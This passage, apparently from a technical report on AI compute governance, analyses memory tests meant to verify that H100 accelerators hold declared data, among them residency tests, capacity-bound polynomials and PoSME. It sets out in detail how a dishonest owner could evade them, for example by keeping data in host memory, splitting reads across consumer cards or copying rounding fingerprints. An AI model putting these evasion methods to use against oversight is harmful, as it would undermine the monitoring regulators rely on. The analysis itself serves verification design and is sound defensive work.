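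The timing device would have to be very close to the memory. In memory-printing, an earlier scheme for detecting malware on phones, the preferred place for the timer was the phone's SIM card, because timing over the mobile network varied too much. Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps, partly because they could require a probe for every server. However, with a nearby probe and a window of 2 microseconds, a cheat would have time for only about 82 hashes, so graphs of 128 labels would be enough and would take about a fifth as much hashing to fill as Amodo's.

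### Disks and leftover memory

Disks are the main obstacle to filling all of a system's memory and storage at once. Amodo tried to fill a 1 TB solid-state drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB, because such drives have a small fast area and the rest is much slower. Writing averaged 160 MiB/s, and filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 TB in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours, though writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this.

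A daily wipe that skipped the disks would take a tray out of service 3 percent of the time. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1 percent. If lost time counts toward that cost, a wipe every three days would meet the stricter target. A daily wipe that included the disks would leave no time for other work. Amodo is considering partial wipes, and data centers that keep storage separate from the trays.

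Some memory always stays unfilled because the machine needs an operating system, drivers and the erasure program to take part in the proof. Amodo hopes to keep this below 1 GiB, but still has to work out how to include the GPU drivers in its stripped-down system. A gibibyte can hold a small language model with 2 billion 4-bit weights. Network switches also contain memory, and Cankaya's open questions include leftover flash capacity that a wipe can't reach.

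## The 2026 residency test on an H100

Amodo's erasure test filled an accelerator's memory, but the verifier then requested one label at a time, which a server can read quickly from almost any kind of memory. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tried what they call a residency test on an H100. The prover must hash a large amount of stored data for each answer, so keeping that data outside the accelerator's memory causes a visible delay.

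The 2026 residency test is meant to monitor accelerators whose owners may have tampered with both the server and the chip. The verifier's data takes up most of the HBM, so an owner who needs that space for an undeclared model has to move the data out, and the next answer to the verifier should then arrive late.

### A random dataset and fresh challenges

The test works as follows:

1. The prover stores a large random dataset in its HBM.
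2. At a random time, the verifier sends a list of fresh random numbers, called nonces.
3. The prover masks the dataset by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the nonces. It uses BLAKE2b, a hash function that is also part of Argon2.
4. It then runs many instances of Argon2id in parallel, which mix in data from unpredictable places in the dataset.
5. It hashes all the results into one short digest and returns it.
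6. The verifier checks that the digest is correct and arrived on time.

The prover loads the dataset only once, so a slow connection does little harm. Sending 60 GB over a 10-gigabit connection takes 48 seconds, and after that the verifier only has to send new nonces. Because the data is random and not generated from a short seed, the prover can't recompute what it deletes.

Each Argon2id instance makes one pass in one lane over 1 MiB, so nearly all of the memory requirement comes from the dataset.

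Monfared and colleagues choose each waiting time evenly between 0 and 120 seconds. An exponential distribution with the same average wait of 60 seconds would have a small advantage, because a challenge would be equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one came. They considered such schedules and found no practical advantage. On their schedule, a challenge follows within 12 seconds of the last one only 10 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the exponential, so a cheat could use the memory for something else just after each answer at less risk. A cheat who did this all day would still be caught more than a hundred times on either schedule.

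### Data in HBM and data in host memory

Monfared and colleagues made 550 measurements with a 60 GB dataset. In the "hot" runs, the dataset was in the H100's HBM. In the "cold" runs, it was in the server's ordinary memory (host memory), and the same H100 read it over PCIe, the link between an accelerator and the rest of the server. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer in the cold runs.

Light takes about 133 milliseconds to travel to the far side of the Earth and back, so even a very distant verifier could notice a gap this large if the network delay were reasonably steady. The researchers could also still tell the two cases apart when they ran the test remotely and read the data once beforehand, which made the answers faster.

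The 2026 residency test measured both the total time and the time the accelerator spent on the computation. A remote verifier can rely only on the total time, which it measures with its own clock, because a dishonest owner could falsify the computation time.

The cold runs represent one way to cheat, in which the H100 still does all the hashing but fetches every byte over a narrow link. A cheat could instead hash the data on a processor next to the host memory. Monfared and colleagues did not test this or any other method.

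### How much data a challenge reads

Monfared and colleagues estimate the delay by dividing the size of the data by the speed of the link. A PCIe 5 link carries about 64 GB/s, so moving 60 GB takes 938 milliseconds, while HBM delivers the same data in 18 milliseconds. If the H100 read the whole dataset and the delay came entirely from the transfer, the gap should be about 920 milliseconds, more than twice the reported figure.

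One explanation is that each challenge reads only part of the dataset. At the link's nominal speed, a gap of 350 milliseconds corresponds to about 23 GB, or 38 percent of the total. A real link is somewhat slower, and at 50 GB/s the figure would be about 18 GB. But a partial read is hard to reconcile with the masking step, which is supposed to pass over the entire dataset.

The H100 may instead read all 60 GB but hash some of it while the rest is still arriving. If the hashing takes 588 milliseconds, a hot run also takes 588 milliseconds, because the HBM supplies data faster than the GPU hashes it. A cold run takes 938 milliseconds, the time the link needs to transfer 60 GB, so the difference is again 350 milliseconds.

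Slow individual reads could also cause a gap with much less data. If each read over the link took half a microsecond longer and had to wait for the one before, 700,000 reads of 64 bytes would add 350 milliseconds but fetch only 45 MB. This is less likely here, because an Argon2id instance with 1 MiB computes only 1,024 blocks, so hundreds of instances would have to run one after another. Monfared and colleagues do not specify how many bytes each challenge reads, and the gap alone isn't enough to work it out.

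### What capacity the test establishes

If a challenge reads from unpredictable places all over the dataset, a prover that has deleted more than a tiny part of it will almost certainly return a wrong digest. A correct digest is therefore good evidence that the prover has the 60 GB somewhere. Only the timing can show that the data is in HBM, because a cheat could return the correct digest with part of the data stored elsewhere.

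If the H100 reads first and hashes afterward, the delay grows in proportion to the amount of data in host memory, by about 5.8 milliseconds per gigabyte. The capacity that the verifier can be sure of then depends on how much delay it tolerates:

| Delay tolerated beyond an honest answer | Data a cheat can keep in host memory | HBM the verifier can be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| 175 milliseconds | 30 GB | 30 GB |
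| 50 milliseconds | 8.6 GB | 51 GB |
| 10 milliseconds | 1.7 GB | 58 GB |

A threshold halfway between the hot and cold times would separate the two cases in the experiment, but a cheat who moved half the dataset would pass.

The link can deliver 37.6 GB in the 588 milliseconds that the hashing takes. If hashing and reading overlap, a cheat could keep that much in host memory without any delay. The verifier could then be sure of even less HBM, only about 22 GB, however strict its threshold.

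The test is also a weak measure of bandwidth. By a rough count, BLAKE2b takes about 20 simple 32-bit operations per byte, and an H100 can do about 16 trillion of these per second. It could therefore hash about 0.8 TB/s, so memory with a quarter of the H100's 3.35 TB/s bandwidth would be fast enough. The Argon2id instances add more arithmetic. A prompt answer shows that the prover's memory is much faster than a PCIe link, but not that it reaches 3.35 TB/s.

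### Running beside language models

Monfared and colleagues also ran the test while the H100 was running language models of several sizes. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion parameters), didn't fit in HBM together with the dataset, so part of the dataset moved to host memory and the answers arrived noticeably later than with the smaller models.

Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 36 GB, which brings the total to 96 GB. At least 16 GB therefore has to leave the memory of an 80 GB accelerator.

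An owner could instead keep the dataset in HBM and move part of the model out. Monfared and colleagues regard the resulting slowdown as a built-in deterrent. An H100 that reads all 36 GB of weights from HBM for every fragment of text could produce at most about 93 fragments per second for a single user. If 16 GB of the weights had to come over the link each time, this maximum would fall to about four.

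This penalty doesn't apply to models small enough to fit in the 20 GB that the dataset leaves free. That space can hold a model with almost 40 billion 4-bit parameters, and the residency test wouldn't detect it.

For comparison, the researchers tried three tests that keep the accelerator busy all the time:

- Hash puzzles built on Argon2id, which the prover solves by trial and error.
- Multiplications of very large matrices.
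- Long chains of squarings, which the prover has to compute in order.

They measured the tests' effects on power use and on the speed of a language model that ran continuously for ten minutes. The three continuous tests noticeably increased power use, and the hash puzzles and squarings also slowed the model. The residency test ran only about once a minute, so it had almost no effect on power use or the model's speed.

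The test's main drawback is the memory it occupies. A 60 GB dataset continuously takes up three quarters of an 80 GB accelerator, and the speed measurements don't account for the loss to an owner whose model no longer fits. The verifier could use a smaller dataset, but that would leave more memory for a cheat to use.

### Thresholds and error rates

Monfared and colleagues leave setting a threshold and reporting error rates to future work. They do not present the test as cryptographic proof.

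Even if all 550 measurements had been honest answers and none had exceeded the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With one challenge every 60 seconds on average, or 1,440 per day, an honest owner might face about eight false alarms daily.

An earlier timing test, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023), did set a threshold. It was designed to check that an NVIDIA A100 was running exactly the code its user had sent. The accelerator computes a checksum over the checking program itself, reading the program in an unpredictable order that depends on the verifier's challenge. The program occupies all the processing units and leaves no idle time, so adding instructions to hide a change should slow the computation down.

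The fastest version of the loop had 428 instructions and ran 100,000 times. An honest run averaged 494.1 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. The researchers set the threshold at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 496.4 milliseconds, and estimated that about 0.5 percent of honest runs would exceed it. They then added one instruction that does nothing, the smallest change a cheat could make. The average rose to 497.7 milliseconds, and the fastest altered run took 496.6 milliseconds, just over the threshold.

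The full design requires the program to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs, to stop a cheat from running an altered copy while computing the checksum over the original. This version lacked that defense. The rewriting forced the A100 to keep fetching new instructions and reduced it to 75 percent of its peak speed, which left idle time that a cheat could exploit. Ivanov and colleagues think NVIDIA could solve the problem with its knowledge of the chip.

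SAGE can detect differences of a few milliseconds because the verifier runs on the same machine, in a protected part of the server's processor. Over a long-distance connection, variation in network delay could easily hide such differences. SAGE also assumes that the verifier already knows the exact model of accelerator, which a memory test is supposed to help establish. Its checksum covers only 512 KiB, which fits in the A100's 40 MB cache, so it doesn't test the HBM.

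Monfared and colleagues could still adopt the method by measuring honest runs on many H100s, setting a threshold from the spread, and looking for the smallest amount of data whose removal pushes an answer past that threshold. That amount would show how much HBM the test secures.

### Computing the expected digest

To check an answer, the verifier needs the correct digest, but Monfared and colleagues do not explain how the verifier gets it. The digest depends on data from all over the dataset, so the verifier can't check a small sample of blocks as it can in the Merkle Tree Proof for Argon2. The obvious way to get the digest is to keep a copy of the dataset and repeat the whole computation.

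SAGE gives some idea of how slow that could be on an ordinary processor. The A100 computed its checksum in half a second, but the verifier took 21.6 seconds on an AMD server and 102 seconds on an Intel one. If a residency digest took as long, a day's 1,440 challenges would take about 9 hours on the AMD server and 41 hours on the Intel one, so the Intel server couldn't keep up with even one accelerator.

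A verifier could compute the digests much faster with an H100, but it would need to own one it trusts. Each digest takes only a moment, so the verifier could share that H100 among many provers, but it would need to load a different dataset for each.

The verifier could also choose the nonces for a whole year in advance, compute the digests, and then delete its copy of the dataset. If it derived the nonces for each challenge from a 32-byte seed and kept a 32-byte digest, the year's 525,600 challenges would take up 34 MB. The stored challenges would have to remain secret, because a prover that obtained them could compute all the answers ahead of time and then use the HBM for something else.

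The matrix puzzles are much easier to check. To test whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so the chance that it passes five independent checks is at most 1 in 32. The matrices in the experiment have 32,768 rows and columns, so five checks take about 1/2,000 as much work as the full multiplication. No similar shortcut exists for checking a hash digest.

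### A fingerprint from rounding errors

Monfared and colleagues propose an addition to the test that should prevent a different model of accelerator from answering. Computers round the result of every calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the outcome. If a machine keeps four significant digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, it gets 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. Accelerators group additions differently, and their software also makes different choices for different chips. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these small differences build up over the many matrix operations in a language model until even a short question can produce different outputs.

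To get a fingerprint, the prover runs a fixed series of such operations on a fixed input and hashes the pattern of rounding errors. It uses this hash as the key for masking the dataset. An accelerator with the wrong fingerprint would produce the wrong mask and so the wrong digest. Monfared and colleagues accept that another accelerator of the same model could pass, and note that the fingerprint does not securely tie the answer to the hardware.

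Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) proposed the idea in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* as a way to make stolen AI models unusable on the wrong machines. They list the same fingerprint for the A40, the RTX A6000 and the RTX 3090 Ti when all three run the same software, although the first two have 48 GB of memory and the RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming card, has 24 GB. This does not support the claim by Monfared and colleagues that the deviations uniquely identify a GPU model.

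The fingerprint also changes with the software. The RTX A6000 has three fingerprints in the list, depending on its versions of PyTorch and CUDA, software used to run AI models on NVIDIA's chips. A verifier would have to require a particular software version or keep a list of fingerprints up to date. The H100 NVL doesn't share its fingerprint with any other card that Clifford and colleagues tested, but their list doesn't include the other versions of the H100.

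*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the PCIe and SXM versions of the A100 gave identical results. The H100 versions may well match too, in which case the fingerprint can't distinguish the one with 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth from the one with 3.35 TB/s.

The fingerprint is also easy to fake. The operations and the input are fixed, so the result is the same short string every time. A cheat needs an H100 only once to get the string, and can then copy it to any machine.

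A cheater may not need an H100. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA accelerators, including the H100. In one test, it exactly matched all 71 million intermediate values from part of a language model. The program builds on *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, in which Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) modeled the matrix circuits of four generations of NVIDIA chips and checked the models against real hardware with ten million random inputs. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes another way to reproduce these circuits' results on ordinary processors.

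These programs also let the verifier compute the correct fingerprint without owning an H100. It could then choose a new input for every challenge, which would prevent a cheat from copying an old result. The cheat would have to emulate the H100 before the deadline, but it could do so if the calculation were small. By Cankaya's figures, a large server processor could emulate at most about 1.6 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a layer of two billion operations would take little more than a millisecond.

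The verifier could make the calculation much larger. An H100 can do several hundred trillion operations per second on matrices, and work that takes it 100 milliseconds would take the server processor about half a minute. A one-second deadline would then rule out emulation on a single processor, but the test would measure the prover's arithmetic speed instead of its memory.

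## Two functions designed to force memory reads

The residency test does not specify how many bytes each answer depends on, and its verifier must repeat the prover's work. *Verifiable Capacity-bound Functions* (Ateniese, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a function that sets a minimum on the number of bits a prover must read from memory for each answer and lets anyone check the answer quickly. PoSME, a 2026 proposal, also forces the prover to read memory, but only one small piece at a time.

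### A minimum number of bits

A verifiable capacity-bound function (VCBF) starts with a setup that produces a large key for the prover and a small one for the verifier. The prover may then prepare its memory in any way it likes, using any amount of computation. Afterward it receives a random challenge *x* and has to return an answer *y*. The function has a minimum capacity of *m* bits if

Pr[*y* is correct, and the prover reads no more than *m* different bits] ≤ *ε*

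for a very small *ε*. The prover's running time does not appear in the definition, so a cheat can't replace missing reads with extra computation, as it can with a memory-hard function. But the definition has to limit the size of the prepared memory, because a prover with unlimited memory could store every answer in a table and look up the right one.

### Why a random polynomial has no short description

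In the construction by Ateniese and colleagues, the verifier picks random coefficients *a₀*, …, *a_d* and sends them to the prover. The answer to a challenge *x* is

*f(x)* = *a₀* + *a₁x* + … + *a_d x^d*

modulo a large prime. Ateniese later proposed the same calculation, with other colleagues, for auditing stored files. The direct way to do it is to read every coefficient.

The values of a polynomial of degree *d* at any *d* + 1 different points determine its coefficients. For example, 4 + *X* + 3*X*² is the only polynomial of degree 2 with the values 4, 8 and 18 at the points 0, 1 and 2. If a cheat could compute *d* + 1 answers from a string much shorter than the coefficients, anyone with that string and the points could compute the same answers and recover the coefficients. The string would then be a compressed copy of the coefficients, which are random. For any given decompression program,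 fewer than one string in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits.

The proof measures compression by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. This measure applies to individual strings, not just to an average, so the bound holds even if the cheat designs its compression after seeing the coefficients. The proof also doesn't need a random oracle.

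The points themselves could carry some information, for example if each one began with the same bits as a coefficient. The proof therefore subtracts slightly more than the length of a challenge from each coefficient. With coefficients of *λ* bits and challenges of *ℓ* bits, the minimum is about

*m* ≈ (*d* + 1)(*λ* − *ℓ* − 2 log₂ *ℓ* − 1)

Ateniese and colleagues calculate a minimum of 0.82 GB for a 1 GB polynomial with 7.82 million coefficients modulo a 1,024-bit prime. By this formula, that minimum corresponds to challenges of about 170 bits.

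### Capacity is proved, reading only in part

A prover can answer at most *d* of the 2^*ℓ* challenges from any given string of *m* bits. A prover with only *m* bits of memory will therefore almost certainly fail, whatever it stores and however it reads that memory. This is a stronger guarantee of memory capacity than any of the memory-hard functions offer.

A prover with more memory can choose which *m* bits to read once it knows the challenge. If it jumps to one place and reads on from there, a memory of *n* bits offers *n* − *m* + 1 different stretches, each good for at most *d* challenges. Its chance of success is then at most about

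(*n* − *m* + 1) · *d* / 2^*ℓ*

which is negligible for any real memory. But each additional jump greatly increases the number of combinations the prover can read, and the bound weakens quickly. For the 1 GB example, the paper's formula implies that a prover making two jumps needs on the order of 10 TB for a one-in-a-million chance. With three jumps the formula guarantees nothing at this size, and real processors make millions of jumps per second.

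A shortcut with many jumps exists in theory. In 2008 Kiran Kedlaya and Christopher Umans described the kind of larger data structure that Ateniese's later storage scheme uses to answer audits with few reads. Its size grows as *d*^(1+*δ*), where *δ* can be any positive constant. With 500 million coefficients and *δ* = 0.1, it would be about seven times as large as the polynomial, before counting constant factors that may make it impractical. In a memory test, the structure would let a cheat answer from a large, slow disk. It is an open question whether some other function can rule this out.

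### Checking the answer

The verifier could keep the polynomial and repeat the calculation, but Ateniese and colleagues use a cheaper method that Kaoutar Elkhiyaoui and three co-authors published in 2016. During setup, the verifier picks a secret number *b* and divides the polynomial by *X*² + *b*:

*f(X)* = (*X*² + *b*) · *Q(X)* + *R(X)*

The remainder *R* has at most two coefficients. In the small example with *b* = 1, *Q* is 3 and *R* is *X* + 1. For the challenge 2, the prover sends the answer 18 and the value *Q*(2) = 3, and the verifier confirms that 5 × 3 + 3 = 18.

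A prover who knew *b* could instead claim that the answer was 13 and send 2, since 5 × 2 + 3 = 13. The setup therefore hides *b*, *Q* and *R* in the exponents of elements of an elliptic-curve group. An operation called a pairing lets the verifier multiply two hidden numbers and check the equation without learning them. The check takes the same small number of group operations for a polynomial of any size.

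Here the security does depend on the prover's computing power, because it assumes that a problem related to Diffie–Hellman key exchange is hard to solve. A prover with unlimited computing power could read only the short verification key and try proofs until one passed. Ateniese and colleagues therefore define the bound on how much the prover reads separately from the security of the proof.

The paper reports no implementation or timings. Making a proof would probably take much longer than computing the answer, because the prover has to combine one hidden coefficient of *Q* for nearly every coefficient of *f*. Each hidden coefficient takes at least as many bits as an ordinary one, so the proving key is at least about as large as the polynomial. A verifier can exclude the time spent making the proof by timing only the answer and accepting the proof later.

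### A 64 GB polynomial on the reference accelerator

Suppose the verifier sends an H100 a polynomial of 64 GB, or 500 million coefficients. At the same ratio as in the 1 GB example, the minimum is 52.5 GB per answer. The least time per evaluation is then

52.5 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 16 milliseconds

An honest prover reads all 64 GB, which takes the H100 at least 19 milliseconds. By a rough count, each coefficient needs about 800 instructions on 32-bit numbers, so the arithmetic may take slightly longer, about 25 milliseconds. Memory with about three quarters of the H100's bandwidth could deliver the data in that time.

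To make the test longer than the network delay, the verifier could require 100 evaluations and derive each new point from the previous answer. If it sent all the points at once, the prover could evaluate them together in a single pass through the memory, a saving that Ateniese and colleagues do not study. With the chain, the minimum reading takes 1.6 seconds on the H100. At 200 GB/s, which Vaverka, Vysocky and Riha (2025), in *Heterogeneous Memory Pool Tuning*, report for the DDR5 memory of a server processor, it takes 26 seconds. (DDR is the ordinary memory in computers and servers.)

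As in the residency test, a verifier that runs the chain in advance has to store only the starting point and the final answer, so it needs no proof. But a group of slower machines could still split the polynomial among themselves.

### PoSME: reads that depend on each other

PoSME stands for "proof of sequential memory execution". Condrey (2026), in *PoSME*, designed it to show that a prover has carried out a long computation that special hardware can't speed up much, for uses such as mining and attesting authorship. The prover first fills an area of memory, called the arena, from a short seed. The recommended arena is 1 GiB and consists of 2^24 blocks, each with 32 bytes of data and a 32-byte hash of the block's history. The prover then carries out 67 million steps. In each one, it does the following:

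1. Take the result of the previous step as the "cursor".
2. Hash the cursor to get an address, read the block there, and hash its contents into the cursor. Do this eight times.
3. Use the cursor to select another block, and overwrite both halves with hashes of the old contents and the cursor.
4. Update the hash tree over the arena, and hash the new root together with the cursor and the previous result.

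The prover can't start a read until it has finished the previous one. The writes stop a cheating prover from recomputing a missing block directly from the seed, because it would have to replay the block's history.

According to Condrey, a cheat that stores half the arena does at least 5.5 times as many hashes. This figure assumes that the cheat also stores the cursor from every step, which takes 2 GiB, twice the size of the arena. The argument treats the hash function as a random oracle. It counts the work for only one way of rebuilding blocks, so it does not rule out one that needs fewer hashes.

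### Checking 128 steps out of 67 million

After the last step, the prover commits to the tree roots from all the steps, and a hash of this commitment and the final result selects 128 steps to check. For each selected step, the prover reveals the blocks that the step read and wrote, and the verifier replays it. The verifier then goes back to the eight steps that last wrote the blocks the selected step read, and to the 64 steps that last wrote the blocks those eight read. At this depth, the proof is about 64 MiB, and Condrey estimates that a desktop computer can check it in 6 milliseconds.

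Condrey presents a theorem that a prover with a false final result can pass only by finding two inputs with the same hash. The theorem can't hold for this proof, because the verifier checks at most 9,344 of the 67 million steps. A cheating prover could divide the run into 80 parts, start each part from a fresh copy of the initial arena, and compute them all at once. Only the 79 steps where two parts meet would be inconsistent, and the verifier would find one of them about 1 percent of the time. The published checks would not catch the fresh copies, because they accept a block from the initial arena at any point in the run.

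Condrey also describes a much shorter proof, of a few kilobytes, that would cover every step and prevent this attack, but it exists only as a design. Until someone implements it, a careful verifier has to repeat the run, which takes two to three minutes.

### The measurements

Condrey timed PoSME with a 1 GiB arena on 17 ordinary computers and servers. A step took 1.8 to 4.1 microseconds. He reports that hashing took 1.3 to 3.1 percent of that time and waiting for memory took the rest.

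These shares do not look like separate measurements, because multiplying them by the step times gives about 55 nanoseconds on every machine, from an Apple laptop chip to cloud servers. That is less than 3 nanoseconds for each of the 20 hashes Condrey counts. BLAKE3, PoSME's hash function, requires about 170 sequential operations per hash, which take about 40 nanoseconds at 4 GHz. A processor can average 3 nanoseconds per hash only by computing many at once, and PoSME's chain prevents that. The count of 20 also omits the hashes needed to update a 24-level tree at each step. Hashing therefore probably takes a large part of each step, and a chip that hashed faster would gain more than he expects.

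He also ran PoSME on four accelerators, two of them with HBM, using a single thread and a 64 MiB arena:

| Accelerator | Memory | Time per step | Time per step on the host processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | GDDR6 | 123 microseconds | 7.1 microseconds |
| L4 | GDDR6 | 99 microseconds | 5.4 microseconds |
| A100 | HBM2e | 121 microseconds | 6.4 microseconds |
| H100 | HBM3 | 82 microseconds | 5.9 microseconds |

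The H100 was 14 times slower than the processor beside it, mainly because a single thread runs slowly on it. Manjunath and Ramachandra M (2026), in *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100*, measured 353 nanoseconds for one read from the H100's HBM. At that speed, reading the nine blocks in a step takes 3.2 microseconds, or 4 percent of the step's total time. The arena was also only slightly larger than the H100's 50 MB cache, so the cache may have served many of the reads.

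### HBM has more bandwidth but not lower latency

Three studies measured HBM and DDR latency on hardware that has both. *Benchmarking High Bandwidth Memory on FPGAs* (2020) provides the figures for the programmable chip, measured without caches, and *Exploring the Performance Benefit of Hybrid Memory System on HPC Environments* (2017) provides those for the older system.

| Hardware | HBM latency | DDR latency | Bandwidth, HBM and DDR |
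|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing system, 2017 | 154 ns | 130 ns | HBM about 4 times as high |
| Programmable chip, 2020 | 138 ns | 107 ns | 425 and 36 GB/s |
| Intel Xeon Max processor, 2025 | about 20% higher than DDR | – | 700 and 200 GB/s |

In all three, a single read from HBM took 18 to 29 percent longer. On the H100, even a read from the L2 cache takes 145 nanoseconds, longer than a read from DDR memory on the programmable chip.

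Condrey gives the opposite order, with HBM3 1.3 times faster than DDR5 at random reads. He calls this a measured result, but the figure that compares the memories uses timings from the industry's specifications. Those timings cover delays inside the memory chips but not the path to the processor. In a revised version, *Proof of Sequential Memory Execution (PoSME)* (2026), Condrey gives 14 to 17 nanoseconds for HBM3 and 26 to 28 for DDR5, again from specifications. He submitted this version as an Internet-Draft in May, and it expired on November 16.

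The draft changes the step so that all its reads go to the same memory bank, a section of the chip that can have only one row open at a time. Each read then has to wait for the bank to close one row and open another. But the draft's checking procedure computes the addresses without this change, so it would reject an honest proof.

A test of dependent reads can't confirm that a prover has HBM. A million reads in a row take 353 milliseconds on an H100 and 107 milliseconds at the programmable chip's DDR latency. A machine with DDR can therefore easily meet any deadline that an H100 can, and it can delay its answer to look like an H100. With a tighter deadline, the verifier could only show that the prover was *not* reading from an H100's memory. Under the draft, provers record how long each step took, but Condrey concedes that a prover can forge these times.

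HBM does better when the reads are independent. Vaverka and colleagues found that HBM was faster than DDR on the Xeon Max for random reads whose addresses were known in advance. To use its full bandwidth, an H100 needs about 1.2 MB of data on the way from memory at any moment, or 18,500 reads of 64 bytes.

The way a program requests data also affects the bandwidth it gets. Manjunath and Ramachandra M measured 3.06 TB/s when each thread requested two pieces of data at a time, but 1.99 TB/s when it requested eight. One of ten launches ran at about half speed for no known reason, so a verifier might have to let an honest prover try again.

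### Many arenas at once

An H100 could fit about 80 parallel copies of PoSME, since each needs its own 1 GiB arena. Assuming a read takes 20 nanoseconds, Condrey calculates that 80 copies would use 256 GB/s, less than 9 percent of the chip's bandwidth. With the measured latency of 353 nanoseconds, they would use about 15 GB/s, or 0.4 percent. He did not run this experiment, but he wants the bandwidth to go unused so that accelerators have no advantage.

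For a memory test, the verifier could choose smaller arenas, down to the draft's minimum of 16 MiB. An H100 has room for about 4,800 of these, which together would use about a quarter of its bandwidth if hashing took no time. But an arena of that size fits in the cache of many server processors. As with small scrypt instances, a prover could also spread the arenas over many machines or reuse the same memory for each arena.

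## Which substitute machines could pass

No existing construction supports all four claims that a memory test may have to establish: capacity, speed, use of a single device, and persistence. The table assumes a task that fills most of an H100's memory, except for PoSME, which uses 1 GiB. "Persistence" appears only where the protocol itself includes repeated audits.

| Test | Claims it supports | Response window | Verifier's cost | Cheapest known way to cheat |
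|---|---|---|---|---|
| scrypt | capacity | about 4 minutes | repeats the run | ordinary server, storing half the table |
| Argon2d, four lanes | capacity | about 8 seconds | checks a few hundred blocks | ordinary server |
| Argon2d, 800 lanes or more | capacity; partly speed and one device | 41 ms at best | checks a few hundred blocks | half the memory, for 1.5 times as long |
| Ethash | capacity, total speed | about 10 seconds | 1 GiB cache, a few seconds | several servers, each with a copy of the dataset |
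| Chia, second format | capacity, persistence | 1–2 seconds | about 1 ms | plots on a hard disk |
| Filecoin | capacity, persistence | 30 seconds or 40 minutes | checks a short proof | sectors on a hard disk |
| Erasure proof | capacity | 1 ms | about 8 minutes, in advance | labels in server memory |
| Residency test | capacity, speed above PCIe, persistence | none set | repeats the computation | part of the data in host memory |
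| 64 GB polynomial | capacity, speed | about 2 seconds for 100 evaluations | a few group operations | several machines with a share each |
| PoSME | capacity of 1 GiB | 2–3 minutes | about 6 ms for a sampled check, which can miss cheating | ordinary computer, which beats an H100 |

Slow storage can pass most of the tests with long time limits. When the limit is short enough to measure speed, several machines can usually pass by splitting the reading among them.

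### Reading 80 GB with other hardware

An H100 needs at least 24 milliseconds to read 80 GB. Manjunath and Ramachandra M measured 91 to 94 percent of the advertised bandwidth when the chip read data in order, so in practice the read takes 25 or 26 milliseconds. Most of the figures below are also advertised ones, so real substitutes would be somewhat slower.

An ordinary server is the obvious substitute. Vaverka and colleagues list 76.8 GB/s for two channels of DDR5, so a processor with twelve channels at that speed would take 174 milliseconds to scan the data. With faster DDR5-6400, at 51.2 GB/s per channel, the scan would take 130 milliseconds, or 65 if two such processors each read half the data. A distant verifier could miss the 106-millisecond gap between an H100 and the one-processor DDR5-6400 server in a single scan, but 50 scans in a row take 1.2 seconds on the H100 and 6.5 seconds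 on that server.

An H100 that has to fetch the data from host memory over PCIe 5 takes 1.25 seconds. A cheater would do this only if the task needed more arithmetic than the server's CPU could handle. Otherwise, the CPU could do the work itself in a tenth of the time.

Flash drives are slower still. samdorey gives 8.5 to 14 GB/s for a PCIe 5 drive, so 24 of them could deliver 80 GB in 240 to 390 milliseconds. A typical 1 TB drive keeps up that speed only in a fast area of about 30 GB, but the 3.3 GB of data on each drive would fit there. To match the H100's speed, a cheat would need 240 to 390 drives.

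Some machines with HBM come much closer. The A100, the accelerator before the H100, has 80 GB at 2 TB/s and takes 40 milliseconds. Intel's Xeon Max, a server processor, has 64 GB of HBM in four stacks, so it would have to keep the other 16 GB in DDR5. At the speeds Vaverka and colleagues measured, it would take about 91 milliseconds.

Some AI accelerators have no HBM. d-Matrix (2025) says its Corsair card has 2 GB of on-chip memory at 150 TB/s and 256 GB of low-power DRAM at 400 GB/s. The card would fail the test because it would take 200 milliseconds, yet d-Matrix lists it at 2,400 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A prover that fails a memory test may therefore still have a powerful AI chip. A test that used only 2 GB would fit in the card's on-chip memory, so the card could be mistaken for 45 H100s.

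Consumer graphics cards are the biggest problem. Four cards, each with 24 GB of memory and about 1 TB/s of bandwidth, can hold 20 GB apiece and read it in 20 milliseconds, so together they read 80 GB faster than an H100.

| Machine | Bandwidth in GB/s | Time to read 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Three RTX 5090 cards | 5,400 | 15 ms |
| Four 24 GB consumer cards | 4,000 | 20 ms |
| Two A100s | 4,000 | 20 ms |
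| **H100** | 3,350 | 24 ms |
| One A100 | 2,000 | 40 ms |
| Xeon Max | 700 from HBM, 200 from DDR5 | 91 ms |
| Twelve channels of DDR5 | 614 | 130 ms |
| d-Matrix Corsair | 400 | 200 ms |
| 24 flash drives | 204–336 | 240–390 ms |
| H100 reading host memory | 64 | 1,250 ms |

The cards are also cheap. Chia Network priced an RTX 5090 at $3,700 in 2026, so three would cost $11,100. Halper's 2024 figure for eight H100s works out to more than $37,500 per H100.

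Matching an H100's bandwidth with ordinary servers would probably cost more than the H100 itself. Condrey estimates that DDR5 machines hold 10 to 20 times as much memory per dollar as accelerators with HBM, depending on the market. By that estimate, a server with 768 GB costs from half as much as an H100 to about the same. A cheat would need six of these servers, which would cost three to six times as much as the accelerator. But an owner with a data center may already have them.

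### Reads that divide and reads that don't

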